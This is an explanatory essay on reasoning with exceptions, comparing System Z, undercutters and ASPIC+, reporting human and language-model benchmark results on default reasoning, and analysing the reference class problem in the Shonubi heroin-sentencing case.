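Judea Pearl's System Z (1990) ranks the rules instead. To show what can go wrong with it, we need one more rule, that birds have wings. We can treat "all penguins are birds" as having no exceptions. The other three rules get their ranks as follows:

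1. A rule is tolerated by a set of rules if some possible animal could fit it without breaking any rule in the set.
2. Rules tolerated by the whole set have rank 0. A robin that flies and has wings fits "birds fly" and "birds have wings" and breaks nothing, so both have rank 0.
3. We set those rules aside and repeat the test on the rest. A penguin that doesn't fly breaks "birds fly", so "penguins don't fly" fails the first test. It passes the second and has rank 1.

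A possible case that breaks no rules has rank 0. Any other case has a rank one higher than the highest-ranked rule it breaks. We then believe whatever is true in all the lowest-ranked cases that fit what we know. Since Tweety is a penguin, there are four cases to consider:

| Possible case | Rules broken | Rank of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Tweety doesn't fly and has wings | Birds fly | 1 |
| Tweety doesn't fly and has no wings | Birds fly; birds have wings | 1 |
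| Tweety flies and has wings | Penguins don't fly | 2 |
| Tweety flies and has no wings | Penguins don't fly; birds have wings | 2 |

Tweety doesn't fly in either of the cases with rank 1, so we get the right answer about flying. But Tweety has wings in only one of them, so we can't conclude that Tweety has wings. The rank of a case depends only on the highest-ranked rule it breaks. Once a case breaks one rule of rank 0, breaking another doesn't change its rank.

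Benferhat and Saffiotti (2013), in *Belief functions and default reasoning*, call this problem "inheritance blocking". They think an object should inherit each property of a broader class unless there is a contradiction about that property. Penguins are exceptional birds when it comes to flying, but they should still inherit the property of having wings.

Counting the broken rules would fix this example, but the result would then depend on how many times someone has written down the same rule. The first case breaks one rule and the second breaks two, so we would expect Tweety to have wings. In another standard example, Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. The two rules conflict and neither is more specific, so we should draw no conclusion. If someone lists the rule about Republicans twice in different words, counting would lead us to conclude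 that Nixon is not a pacifist. Benferhat and Saffiotti also list redundancy among the problems that a logic of this kind has to solve, and say that one of their systems solves them all.

### What the rules guarantee

System Z is more reasonable than it looks if "birds fly" means that nearly all birds fly. Suppose that each of the three rules holds in at least 99% of cases and that there are 10,000 birds. Then at most 100 birds don't fly, and since at least 99% of penguins don't fly, at most 101 of the birds can be penguins. The two rules about flying can both hold only if penguins are rare among birds, which is why we can't rely on what is true of birds in general when we know that Tweety is a penguin.

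The same figures allow 100 birds to have no wings, and these could be the 100 penguins that don't fly. So the rules don't guarantee that even one penguin in fifty has wings. To conclude that Tweety has wings, we need an extra presumption, like Pollock's, that narrowing a class makes no difference until we have reason to think it does.

Wings are a risky example for this presumption, because animals use them to fly. Moas, the extinct giant birds of New Zealand, couldn't fly and had no wings at all. Someone who knows only that penguins don't fly might reasonably hesitate to say they have wings. She has much less reason to doubt that they have feathers, but System Z blocks that conclusion too.

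Not every rule of this kind describes most members of a class. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) point out in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* that "Canadians are right-handed" is false, although most Canadians are. "Ducks lay eggs" is true, even though male ducks don't. The statistical reading therefore fits rules about what is normally the case better than it fits ordinary English generalizations.

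### Ranking the rules or switching one off

Another approach is to state outright that "penguins don't fly" has priority over "birds fly". Each rule gives us an argument about whether Tweety flies. The two arguments rebut each other, and we accept the one based on the penguin rule because that rule has priority. Nothing rebuts the argument that Tweety has wings, so we can keep that conclusion.

Pollock's approach is to undercut the inference from being a bird to flying. Prakken and Horty work through three arguments in his system:

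- Tweety looks like a penguin and is therefore a penguin and a bird. Nine out of ten observed birds fly, so most birds do. Therefore Tweety flies.
- Tweety looks like a penguin and is therefore a penguin. Bob, an ornithologist, says that most penguins can't fly, so most can't. Therefore Tweety doesn't fly.
- Tweety is a penguin, penguins are birds, and most penguins can't fly. Therefore the fact that most birds fly is no reason to think that Tweety does.

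If the arguments are equally strong, the first two defeat each other, and without the third we would have to suspend judgment. But the third undercuts the first, and nothing attacks the third. The second then has no undefeated attacker, so we should conclude that Tweety doesn't fly. The third argument uses the same specificity defeater as the surgeon's reasoning about Ruth, but without exact figures. It applies only to flying, so it doesn't affect the rule about wings.

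In a 2012 book, John Horty gave a more general account of switching off rules. His version of default logic includes rules whose conclusion is that another rule should be excluded from consideration. With such a rule, we could exclude "birds fly" when reasoning about a penguin. Prakken and Horty connect this with the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In Raz's example, a father has promised to consider only his son's interests when choosing a school. The cost of a school is still a reason against it, but his promise excludes that reason, however strong it is.

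Priorities and undercutters give the same answer about Tweety, but different answers about some other birds. *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (2019) describes a restricted form of English, called PENG, that allows two kinds of exception. Penguins are a "strong exception" to "birds fly" because they don't fly. An injured eagle is a "weak exception" because we can't tell whether it flies. A priority can't handle the eagle, because it needs a competing rule to rank above "birds fly", and there is no rule that injured birds don't fly. An undercutter can, because it blocks "birds fly" without implying that the eagle doesn't fly.

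They also differ when the more specific rule fails. Suppose an engineer has strapped a jet pack to Tweety, and we have no idea whether it works. We should no longer rely on "penguins don't fly". If that rule merely took priority over "birds fly", then "birds fly" now applies again, and we would reach the absurd conclusion that Tweety flies because birds do. If being a penguin switches off "birds fly", that rule stays off, and we draw no conclusion about whether Tweety flies.

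The drawback of Horty's method is that someone has to write a separate exclusion for each exception. Pollock's defeater follows from what we know about penguins, so nobody has to add it by hand.

### The definitions in ASPIC+

ASPIC+, a later version of the ASPIC framework, includes both mechanisms. It builds arguments from premises by applying strict rules, which have no exceptions, and defeasible rules. Some premises are axioms, which nobody can attack, and the rest are ordinary premises. Each defeasible rule can have a name, which works like a statement that the rule applies. Yuste-Ginel (2026), in *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks*, gives the definitions. In simplified wording, with A and B for arguments:

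- A undermines B if A's conclusion contradicts an ordinary premise of B.
- A rebuts B if A's conclusion contradicts something that B infers, at the last step or an earlier one, by a defeasible rule.
- A undercuts B if A's conclusion contradicts the name of a defeasible rule used in B.
- A defeats B if A undercuts B, or if A undermines or rebuts B and is not weaker than the part of B that it attacks.

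(The full definition also lets some one-way conflicts succeed regardless of strength.)

If neither argument about Tweety's flying is weaker, each defeats the other. If we rank the argument from "penguins don't fly" above the one from "birds fly", only the higher-ranked argument defeats the other. But if we add a rule that penguins are exceptions to "birds fly", the resulting undercutter defeats the argument from "birds fly" even if we consider that argument stronger.

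This differs from Pollock, who required an undercutter to be at least as strong as its target. Suppose we know for certain that Tweety is a bird, and our only evidence that Tweety is a penguin is a blurred photograph. In ASPIC+, an argument based on the photograph undercuts "birds fly", however blurred the photograph is. If nothing else is relevant, we should then conclude that Tweety doesn't fly. Pollock's requirement seems better here, since weak evidence for an exception shouldn't defeat a strong argument.

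A defender of ASPIC+ can answer that we should directly attack the weak step, the inference from the photograph. Most birds in the neighborhood are not penguins, which gives us an argument that Tweety isn't one. This argument rebuts the inference, and the comparison of strengths applies to that rebuttal. This works when we have such an argument, but Pollock's requirement protects us even when we don't.

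The photograph also shows why it matters how we compare arguments. Suppose there is no undercutter, and "penguins don't fly" has priority over "birds fly". *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) explains that the last-link principle compares only the last defeasible rules in two arguments, so we should conclude that Tweety doesn't fly. The weakest-link principle also considers earlier steps, so the blurred photograph makes the penguin argument the weaker one, and we should conclude that Tweety flies.

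The definition of rebutting also has an odd consequence. Suppose one witness says that Tweety is a penguin and another, equally reliable, says that Tweety is a canary. We add the strict rule that penguins are not canaries. From the first witness's testimony we can infer that Tweety isn't a canary, which rebuts the second witness's testimony. The second witness's testimony can't rebut this conclusion, because it comes from a strict rule. So the first witness wins just because of the direction in which we wrote the rule. If we also include the reverse rule, that canaries are not penguins, we get the expected tie. Cramer and Friese (2026), in *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support*, note that proofs of ASPIC+'s consistency assume we include such reversed rules. They propose a version of ASPIC+ in which arguments can also rebut conclusions reached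 by strict rules.

### A rule that should lose

Delgrande and Schaub propose working out which rules are more specific and then building the result into whichever logic one prefers. This leaves open whether the more specific rule should always win. It should if specificity is a principle of logic, but if specificity is only one reason for ranking one rule above another, other reasons can outweigh it.

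One argument for the first view is that a specific rule would otherwise be useless. Every penguin is a bird, so "penguins don't fly" would never apply if "birds fly" took precedence, whereas "birds fly" still applies to robins and eagles if the penguin rule does. The statistical reading also supports this view. If nearly all birds fly and nearly all penguins don't, then penguins must be exceptional birds.

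But suppose a country's constitution says citizens may vote, and a town passes an ordinance saying that citizens who own no property may not. Ann is a citizen of the town and owns no property. The rules have the same form as the ones about Tweety, but Ann should be able to vote, because a constitution has more authority than an ordinance. It doesn't matter that the ordinance will then never apply to anyone.

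A more specific rule can lose to a less specific one even when both are valid. Applying specificity only to valid rules might therefore exclude the ordinance, but it wouldn't remove every counterexample. For example, a sergeant has given the cooks a standing order to fetch bread from town every evening. The captain learns of an ambush on the road and orders the whole company, including the cooks, to stay in camp that night. The cooks should stay in camp, although the sergeant's order is more specific. His order is still valid, and they should obey it again the next evening.

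Specificity doesn't explain every legal exception either. Antoniou gives the example of a German law under which the authorities usually expel foreigners who commit crimes, but not political refugees. Neither class includes the other, since many political refugees have committed no crime and many foreigners who commit crimes are not political refugees. The exception takes precedence because the lawmakers intended it to, and Antoniou represents it as a strict rule.

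Specificity therefore seems to work differently for facts than for rules of conduct. Learning that Tweety is a penguin gives us more information about Tweety, and it would be irrational to ignore it. When lawmakers or officers issue a specific rule, we can usually presume that they meant it as an exception to a general one, but we can give up that presumption if someone with more authority issued the general rule. Even with facts, the specific rule must be reliable. If "penguins don't fly" were only a rumor, we might do better to rely on a well-established rule about birds. In Horty's system, specificity, authority and reliability can each be a reason to give one rule priority over another, and we can reason about which of them matters more.

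### How people reason about exceptions

In 1989 the computer scientist Vladimir Lifschitz published 25 test problems for logics of this kind, along with the answers researchers generally accepted. The researchers had relied on their own intuitions. Elio and Pelletier tested whether other people shared those intuitions (*Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems*, 1993).

They gave four of the problems to 80 psychology students, each in two versions with different stories. In one story, electric drills are normally in the utility cabinet, but the Craftsman drill is on the workbench, and the students had to say where the Black & Decker drill is. The accepted answer is the cabinet, because the exception is no evidence about where other drills are. The students could write any answer, including "can't tell". They applied the rule 58.5% of the time, treated the second object like the exception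 10% of the time, gave some other answer 13.9% of the time, and said they couldn't tell 17.6% of the time.

The students applied the rule least often in a problem where each object was an exception to a different rule. Heavy blocks are normally on the table and normally red. Block A isn't on the table, and block B isn't red. The accepted answer is that B is on the table, just as Tweety has wings. Elio and Pelletier suggest that people who find an object unusual in one way expect it to be unusual in others. If so, the students' reasoning was closer to the cautious inferences of System Z than to the answer most logicians wanted.

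They also applied the rule less often when the story described similarities between the two objects. Elio and Pelletier (1996), in *On Reasoning with Default Rules and Exceptions*, examined which similarities matter. In one story, medical journals are usually in the health sciences library, but *Cardiac News* is in a departmental reading room. The students had to say where another journal, *Drug Developments*, was. One group read nothing about what the journals had in common. A second group read that both came out monthly in light-blue covers. A third read that both were very expensive, that copies had gone missing, and that medical students used them every day, which could explain why *Cardiac News* was somewhere else. Each group had 23 students, and the table combines their answers to four such problems.

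| What the two objects had in common | Follows the rule | Breaks the rule | Other answer | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing mentioned | 70% | 12% | 11% | 7% |
| Superficial features | 54% | 18% | 25% | 3% |
| Features that could explain the exception | 45% | 19% | 15% | 21% |

According to the accepted answers, all three groups should have applied the rule every time. But the third group had a good reason not to. *Drug Developments* belongs to the narrower class of expensive journals that people steal, and the only journal in that class whose location the students knew was not in the library. This gave them some reason to doubt that the general rule applied, and a weaker reason to think that *Drug Developments* was in the reading room. Students in the third group followed the rule less often than those in the first, and the answer that gained most was "can't tell", as we would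 expect if they treated the shared features as an undercutter.

The evidence for an effect of similarity is not strong. A statistical model without that effect fitted the data worse, but not badly enough to be rejected at the usual 5% level (p = 0.068). Elio and Pelletier also couldn't explain why superficial features produced so many "other" answers.

### How language models do

Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 language models on 20 patterns of reasoning with exceptions, including the one about Tweety. Another was the pattern behind the missing wings: dogs are hairy and have four legs, Fido is a three-legged dog, so Fido is hairy. The models had to answer yes or no. Several of the best models did well on many of the patterns. Asking models to reason step by step often lowered their accuracy, by about 11 percentage points on average among those that had scored above 75% without this instruction.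 Most models also confused defeasible inferences with deductive ones, or treated "birds fly" as if it meant "all birds fly".

*DERELAB* (2026) turns Lifschitz's problems about blocks into conversations in which new facts arrive one at a time. To make a model withdraw a conclusion, the program states, at random, either that a block lacks the property in question or that the block is an exception to the rule. This fairly tests whether the model withdraws the conclusion. But the first message rebuts the conclusion, and the second may be only an undercutter, so the test can't show whether the model distinguishes the two kinds of defeater.

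ArgGYM tests this directly with 1,440 problems in twelve tasks, all based on ASPIC+, and a program checks the answers. In the defeat diagnosis task, a model gets premises, rules and preferences written in symbols, and a claim that they fail to justify. It must say whether the claim is defeated or undecided, find every point at which the support for it fails, name the defeater, and classify each attack as undermining, rebutting or undercutting. In some problems it must also explain why a counterattack on the defeater fails. An answer counts as complete only if all of this is correct, but a separate score gives partial credit.

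Deveci and colleagues tested 18 models, many at several levels of reasoning effort. The table shows some of the results at each model's best overall setting.

| Model | Complete diagnoses | Score with partial credit | Complete answers on all twelve tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.8% | 94.1% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.5% | 93.6% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 50.8% | 88.2% | 45.0% |
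| Qwen3.8 27B | 50.0% | 92.3% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 25.8% | 69.8% | 27.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 20.0% | 64.0% | 29.0% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best overall result, but diagnosis was its worst task. More reasoning raised its overall score from 61.5% to 82.4%, but its share of complete diagnoses stayed at 57.5%. Its partial-credit score shows that it usually found the right defeaters and classified them correctly, since a failure point earns credit only if the kind of attack is right. However, a single mistake in a long answer made the diagnosis incomplete.

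Training helped less with this sort of analysis than with constructing arguments. Deveci and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5 4B, by rewarding it for correct answers to new problems. Its share of complete answers rose from 24.4% to 80.0% on the six tasks that involve changing a set of rules to get a required result, but only from 16.4% to 26.6% on the six that involve analysis or translation into symbols, including diagnosis.

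The study didn't include any of Anthropic's models or OpenAI's proprietary ones, so the results don't show how well the strongest models can do. The symbols also make part of the task easier. In ArgGYM, an undercutter always contradicts the name of a rule, so a model can recognize one by its form. Someone who hears that an eagle is injured has to know something about eagles and injuries to tell whether this is a reason to think it can't fly or only a reason not to assume it can.

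## A drug courier's sentence

On December 10, 1991, Charles Shonubi flew from Lagos to New York's JFK airport by way of Amsterdam. A customs inspector became suspicious, and an X-ray showed foreign bodies in Shonubi's digestive tract. Over the next two days he passed 103 balloons of heroin. A jury convicted him of importing the drug and possessing it with intent to distribute.

Shonubi's sentence depended mainly on the weight of the heroin. Under the federal Sentencing Guidelines, the judge had to count the heroin in the balloons and any that Shonubi had brought in on related trips. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, found that Shonubi had made seven earlier smuggling trips since September 1990. Because he wasn't caught on those trips, nobody had weighed what he carried.

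### Three sentences

Newman (1997), the chief judge of the appeals court, recounts in *United States v. Shonubi* how the estimates changed. A chemist picked four balloons at random, averaged the weight of the heroin in them and multiplied it by 103 to get 427.4 grams. In 1992 Weinstein multiplied this by eight to get 3,419.2 grams. He sentenced Shonubi to 151 months in prison. The sentencing range for the last load alone would have been 78 to 97 months.

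In 1993 the appeals court accepted the finding of eight trips but vacated the sentence, because it wanted "specific evidence" of how much Shonubi had carried on the other seven. It also ordered an increase because Shonubi had lied at his trial. Weinstein then held a long hearing and received the records of 117 other Nigerians whom officers had arrested at JFK with swallowed heroin during the period of Shonubi's trips. He found a lower total amount of heroin, but the increase for perjury brought the sentence back to what it had been. In 1997 the appeals court vacated the new sentence and told him to count only the last load.

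| Year | Heroin counted | Guideline range | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 3,419.2 grams | 151 to 188 months | 151 months |
| 1995 | 1,000 to 3,000 grams | 151 to 188 months | 151 months |
| 1997 | 427.4 grams | 97 to 121 months | 97 months |

The estimate was therefore worth 54 months in prison.

### The estimate as a direct inference

The 117 loads had a mean of 432.1 grams and a median of 414.5. The government's expert, David Boyum, had a computer pick seven of them at random, add up their weights, and repeat this 100,000 times. In 75% of the runs, the seven loads came to more than 2,712.6 grams. We can restate Boyum's reasoning in four steps:

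1. The 117 loads are a fair sample of the loads that Nigerian couriers swallowed and carried through JFK in that period.
2. So about 75% of groups of seven such loads weigh more than 2,712.6 grams.
3. Shonubi's seven earlier loads are a group of seven such loads.
4. So the probability that they weighed more than 2,712.6 grams is 0.75.

The step from 1 to 2 is an induction from a sample. The step from 2 and 3 to 4 is a direct inference, like the actuary's inference from young male drivers to Dan.

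The court also had estimates from David Schum, one of two experts it had appointed. He put a pound of powdered sugar into 103 balloons, considered the task of swallowing them, and concluded that couriers have to learn to carry so much. He assumed that Shonubi's first load was as small as the smallest of the 117 (about 55 grams, judging from Schum's total) and that later loads rose in equal steps to 427.4 grams. This gave a total of 1,930 grams for all eight trips, or 1,479 grams if Shonubi learned more slowly.

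Weinstein also made his own estimate. He put the probability that Shonubi was smuggling at 99% for the last trip, 95% for the one before, and five points less for each earlier trip, down to 65% for the first. He multiplied each probability by a deliberately low guess at the load and got a total of 2,110 grams.

All these totals exceed 1,000 grams, the amount that Shonubi's 1995 sentence required. He was carrying 427.4 grams when customs stopped him on his last trip, so the other seven loads needed to total only 572.6 grams. That is about 82 grams each, less than a fifth of his last load. The court could therefore have been badly wrong about his average load and still have been right about the sentence.

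### Toll collectors and first-time couriers

Shonubi's day job was collecting tolls on the George Washington Bridge. In *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, the mathematician James Franklin (2010) asks why the court should compare Shonubi with Nigerian couriers at JFK rather than with other toll collectors. The table lists the main candidate groups and the figures for them from Newman's opinion.

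| Class | Figures on their loads | Could they defeat Boyum's estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian couriers caught at JFK | 117 loads, averaging 432.1 grams | No, the estimate comes from them |
| Couriers in general | None | No, because this class is broader |
| First-time couriers | None, only opinions | Yes, for the first load, if there is good reason to think first loads are lighter |
| Experienced couriers | None, apart from Shonubi's own last load | Yes, for the later loads, if they differ from the average |
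| Toll collectors | None | No |

The court had already found that Shonubi smuggled heroin, and toll collectors who smuggle heroin bring in more than the average toll collector, who presumably brings in none. His smuggling is therefore a specificity defeater for any inference from his job to the amount he carried. Using his job to challenge Boyum's estimate would require figures on Nigerian couriers who also collect tolls, and Shonubi may have been the only one. His job is as irrelevant to the weight of his loads as Martha's name was to Dan's driving.

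First-time couriers are a more serious candidate for a more specific reference class. Nobody had weighed their loads separately, but Pollock's defeater doesn't require figures. If the court had good reason to think that couriers start small, it couldn't apply the average of 432.1 grams to Shonubi's early trips.

It had some reason, though not a strong one. Besides Schum's experiment with the sugar, Weinstein had asked the other judges in his district to rate five hypotheses about couriers from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (likely). One was that couriers start with small loads and increase them, and another was that they carry nearly as much as they can from the beginning. If couriers do start small, that defeats the inference to 2,712.6 grams. But Schum had already allowed for this, and his totals are still above 1,000 grams. The defeater bears on whether Shonubi carried more than 3,000 grams in all,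 which would have raised his offense by another two levels.

A second narrower class in the case is sets of loads carried by a single courier. Boyum's computer mixed loads from different couriers, but Shonubi carried all seven of his. Some couriers are probably bolder than others, so seven loads carried by one man are more likely to be all heavy or all light than seven from different couriers. This is a reason to doubt the figure of 75%, but it doesn't clearly help Shonubi. If each courier always carried the same amount, his seven earlier loads would have weighed 7 × 427.4 grams, or about 2,992 grams.

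### Couriers whom customs caught

All 117 loads in the records came from couriers officers caught, but Shonubi's seven earlier loads got through. If officers are more likely to catch couriers with heavier loads, the recorded loads will tend to be heavier than the ones officers miss.

Suppose that couriers made 1,000 trips with 100 grams and 970 trips with 500 grams, and that customs caught 2% of the light loads and 10% of the heavy ones. The records would then contain 20 light loads and 97 heavy ones, for a total of 117 loads averaging about 432 grams, just as in the real records. But the loads that got through would average only about 288 grams.

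This objection is also an undercutter, but it attacks the induction from the sample, whereas a specificity defeater attacks the direct inference. It would apply even if Shonubi were a typical courier. It gives no reason to think that he carried little, and the sample could even be biased toward smaller amounts. Weinstein also put to the judges the hypothesis that officers are more likely to catch first-time smugglers. If those smugglers carry less than others, the average in the records is too low.

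Michael Finkelstein, the defense's statistician, used a similar point to explain why the court could extrapolate from four balloons to 103 but not from one trip to eight. The chemist had picked the balloons at random, so a heavy balloon was no more likely to be tested than a light one. Officers don't stop drug couriers at random, and whatever leads them to stop one may be related to how much he is carrying. Newman thought this point applied especially to the 117 couriers.

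This seems a good objection to the exact figure, but it weakens the claim that Shonubi carried at least 1,000 grams in all less, since even at 288 grams a trip his total would have been about 2,450 grams.

### A class that nobody has counted

A defense lawyer might instead say that some other class could fit Shonubi better, such as couriers with steady jobs or those who work for the same supplier. On Pollock's account, this suggestion is not a defeater. Knowing that Shonubi belongs to a narrower class matters only if there is reason to think that loads in that class are different. If the mere possibility of a difference were enough, it would defeat every statistical inference. It would even defeat the one about the 103 balloons, because someone could always suggest that the balloons he swallowed last were smaller.

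The possibility can still matter in court. A surgeon who hasn't read her patient's chart may reason correctly from what she knows and still be careless for not reading it. A court can decide which side has to gather the information. If the government could have found out how much first-time couriers carry and didn't try, a judge might hold that against it without thinking the estimate was unreasonable.

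In a 2001 paper, Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson used the Shonubi case to argue that the choice of reference class leaves uncertainty that the numbers don't reflect. Boyum's 75% accounts for differences between loads, but not for doubt about whether the 117 couriers are the right people to compare Shonubi with, or whether his loads stayed much the same from trip to trip.

Boyum and Schum used the same 117 records, but their assumptions mattered far more than the chance variation that Boyum measured. In his first calculation, Schum put the total for the seven earlier loads at about 1,503 grams. If Boyum's totals are roughly normally distributed, the probability of a total that low under his method is less than one in a thousand.

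Colyvan still holds a view of this kind. Steele and Colyvan discuss "naked" statistical evidence, meaning group statistics with almost nothing about the particular person. They think it lies at the extreme of a continuum, where a case is most open to challenge because of "meta-uncertainty" about the statistical model behind it. They deny that other evidence has some special quality that naked statistical evidence lacks.

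Thorn replies to the 2001 paper briefly in a footnote, saying that both his theory and Pollock's can adequately deal with the example. He doesn't show how, but he seems right about the choice between classes. The specificity rule explains why the court should ignore toll collectors and what it would have to learn about first-time couriers before setting the average aside. But the court can't use the rule to work out whether heavier loads are easier to detect or how quickly couriers learn. On those questions, Colyvan, Regan and Ferson have a valid objection to the figure of 75%, though not to every conclusion someone might draw from the records.

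### Letting statisticians choose the class

Lawyers have drawn different conclusions from the problem. Rhee (2007), in *Probability, Policy and the Problem of Reference Class*, calls the objectivity of such statistics illusory because a probability changes with the class someone chooses. Nance (2007), in *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference*, answers that we can still use formal methods after choosing a class, even though the choice takes judgment.

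Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, wants to make the choice of class more rigorous. He argues that it is the same problem as choosing a curve to fit a set of points. A very wavy curve can pass through every point, but it fits the random noise in the data and so predicts new points badly. Very narrow classes have the same fault, while very broad ones are like a straight line that misses a real bend. Cheng therefore thinks courts can choose classes with criteria such as Akaike's, as the actuary could when deciding whether to divide her drivers.

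He admits that nobody knows how to find the best model. But in a trial each side proposes a class, and the court only needs to decide which is better. He doesn't want to leave this to the jury's intuition. Jurors would reject an absurd class, such as women who own blue handbags and like sushi, but for that reason lawyers will propose only plausible ones.

Suppose the records had shown that half of the 117 couriers were on their first trip. If loads vary as much as Boyum's simulation implies, with a standard deviation of about 175 grams, Akaike's criterion would favor separate averages for the two halves if the averages differed by more than about 46 grams. But the court had no such records. Boyum and Schum also disagreed about the curve of a courier's loads over successive trips, since Boyum assumed that it stays level and Schum that it rises. For Shonubi's own loads, the court had only one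 point, his last trip, and both curves can pass through it. The criterion also can't correct a biased sample, because it estimates how well a model will predict further cases like those in the data, and the data covered only couriers whom customs had caught.

Franklin considers Cheng's approach workable but prefers a simpler one, called feature selection. A feature is relevant if it is correlated with what we want to predict, and the right class consists of the cases that share all the individual's relevant features. We can learn which features are relevant from data or background knowledge, which lawyers can challenge by cross-examination. It was reasonable to believe that being a Nigerian drug courier was relevant to how much Shonubi carried and that collecting tolls was not.

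This is close to Pollock's presumption of irrelevance. If too few people share all the relevant features, we again face the problem of overlapping classes, which Franklin regards as unsolved.

Franklin also doubts the theory behind Cheng's criteria. The criteria favor models with few parameters, but some methods that use many parameters predict just as well if the resulting curve is smooth. He thinks simplicity helps only because simple curves are usually smooth.

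### Evidence about Shonubi himself

The appeals court rejected the records of the 117 couriers mainly because they showed what other people had done, rather than because of any of these statistical objections. Newman conceded that the records "arguably provided some basis for an estimate", but he required specific evidence about Shonubi, such as his own drug records, his admissions, or testimony about his dealings. That evidence could be circumstantial, as a dealer's records are.

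The court insisted on a stricter kind of evidence because so much depended on the judge's finding under the Guidelines. Judges had always been free to consider crimes for which the defendant had no conviction, but the Guidelines required them to punish such crimes exactly as if a jury had convicted him. According to Newman, no state had a system like this. A person convicted of distributing 50 grams of heroin faced up to 41 months in prison. If the judge found that he had distributed another 550 grams, he faced up to 97 months, the same as if the jury had convicted him of distributing all 600.

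This requirement resembles one of Raz's exclusionary reasons, because the judge had to set the statistics aside although they were still evidence. It isn't a rebutting defeater, since it gives no reason to think that Shonubi's earlier loads were light, or an undercutting one, since it gives no reason to doubt that other couriers are a guide to what he carried. Even a perfect random sample of thousands of couriers wouldn't have satisfied it.

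Weinstein welcomed the shorter sentence as just but thought the court's reasoning was wrong. Weinstein (1997), in *United States v. Shonubi*, points out that under the federal rules, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The rules admit all relevant evidence unless the Constitution, Congress or the Supreme Court provides otherwise, and they have no category of "specific" evidence. He accepts that the law may require special evidence for policy reasons, as the Constitution does when it requires two witnesses or a confession in open court for treason. But he says the appeals court relied on no such policy. That seems unfair to Newman, who explained the policy at some length. Weinstein's better point is that an appeals court has no authority to create a category of "specific" evidence.

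He also mentions that some courts avoid unjust sentences by raising the burden of proof. On his figures, this would have helped Shonubi only if the court had required proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Weinstein equated that standard with a probability of 95%, which only two trips reached, for a total of 752 grams. At 70%, his figure for clear and convincing evidence, seven trips counted and the total was 1,964 grams.

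The legal scholar Peter Tillers (2004), in *Are You Burdened by Your Reference Classes?*, distinguishes unfair inferences from false ones. The statistics affected only Shonubi's punishment, since a jury had already found him guilty, but Tillers asks whether people should bear heavier burdens because of traits such as race or national origin. Adrian Zuckerman had argued that this is wrong and that courts can avoid it. Tillers doubts that they can avoid it altogether, but thinks society should sometimes refuse to draw an inference because of its consequences, even when refusing has drawbacks. If he is right, a court could have refused to use other Nigerians' conduct to lengthen Shonubi's sentence, however accurate the estimate was.

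The same appeals court, the Second Circuit, has continued to allow some extrapolation. In *United States v. Persaud*, it upheld an estimate of the drugs in an unseized shipment because the trial judge had compared that shipment's weight with the weights of seized ones. Under its decision in *United States v. Pauling* (2019), a jury may also extrapolate a quantity from evidence that logically supports doing so. Weinstein's first estimate was also based on Shonubi's own conduct, since it multiplied his last load by eight. But the judge in *Persaud* knew the weight of the unseized shipment, whereas all that anyone knew about Shonubi's seven earlier loads was that he had probably carried them.
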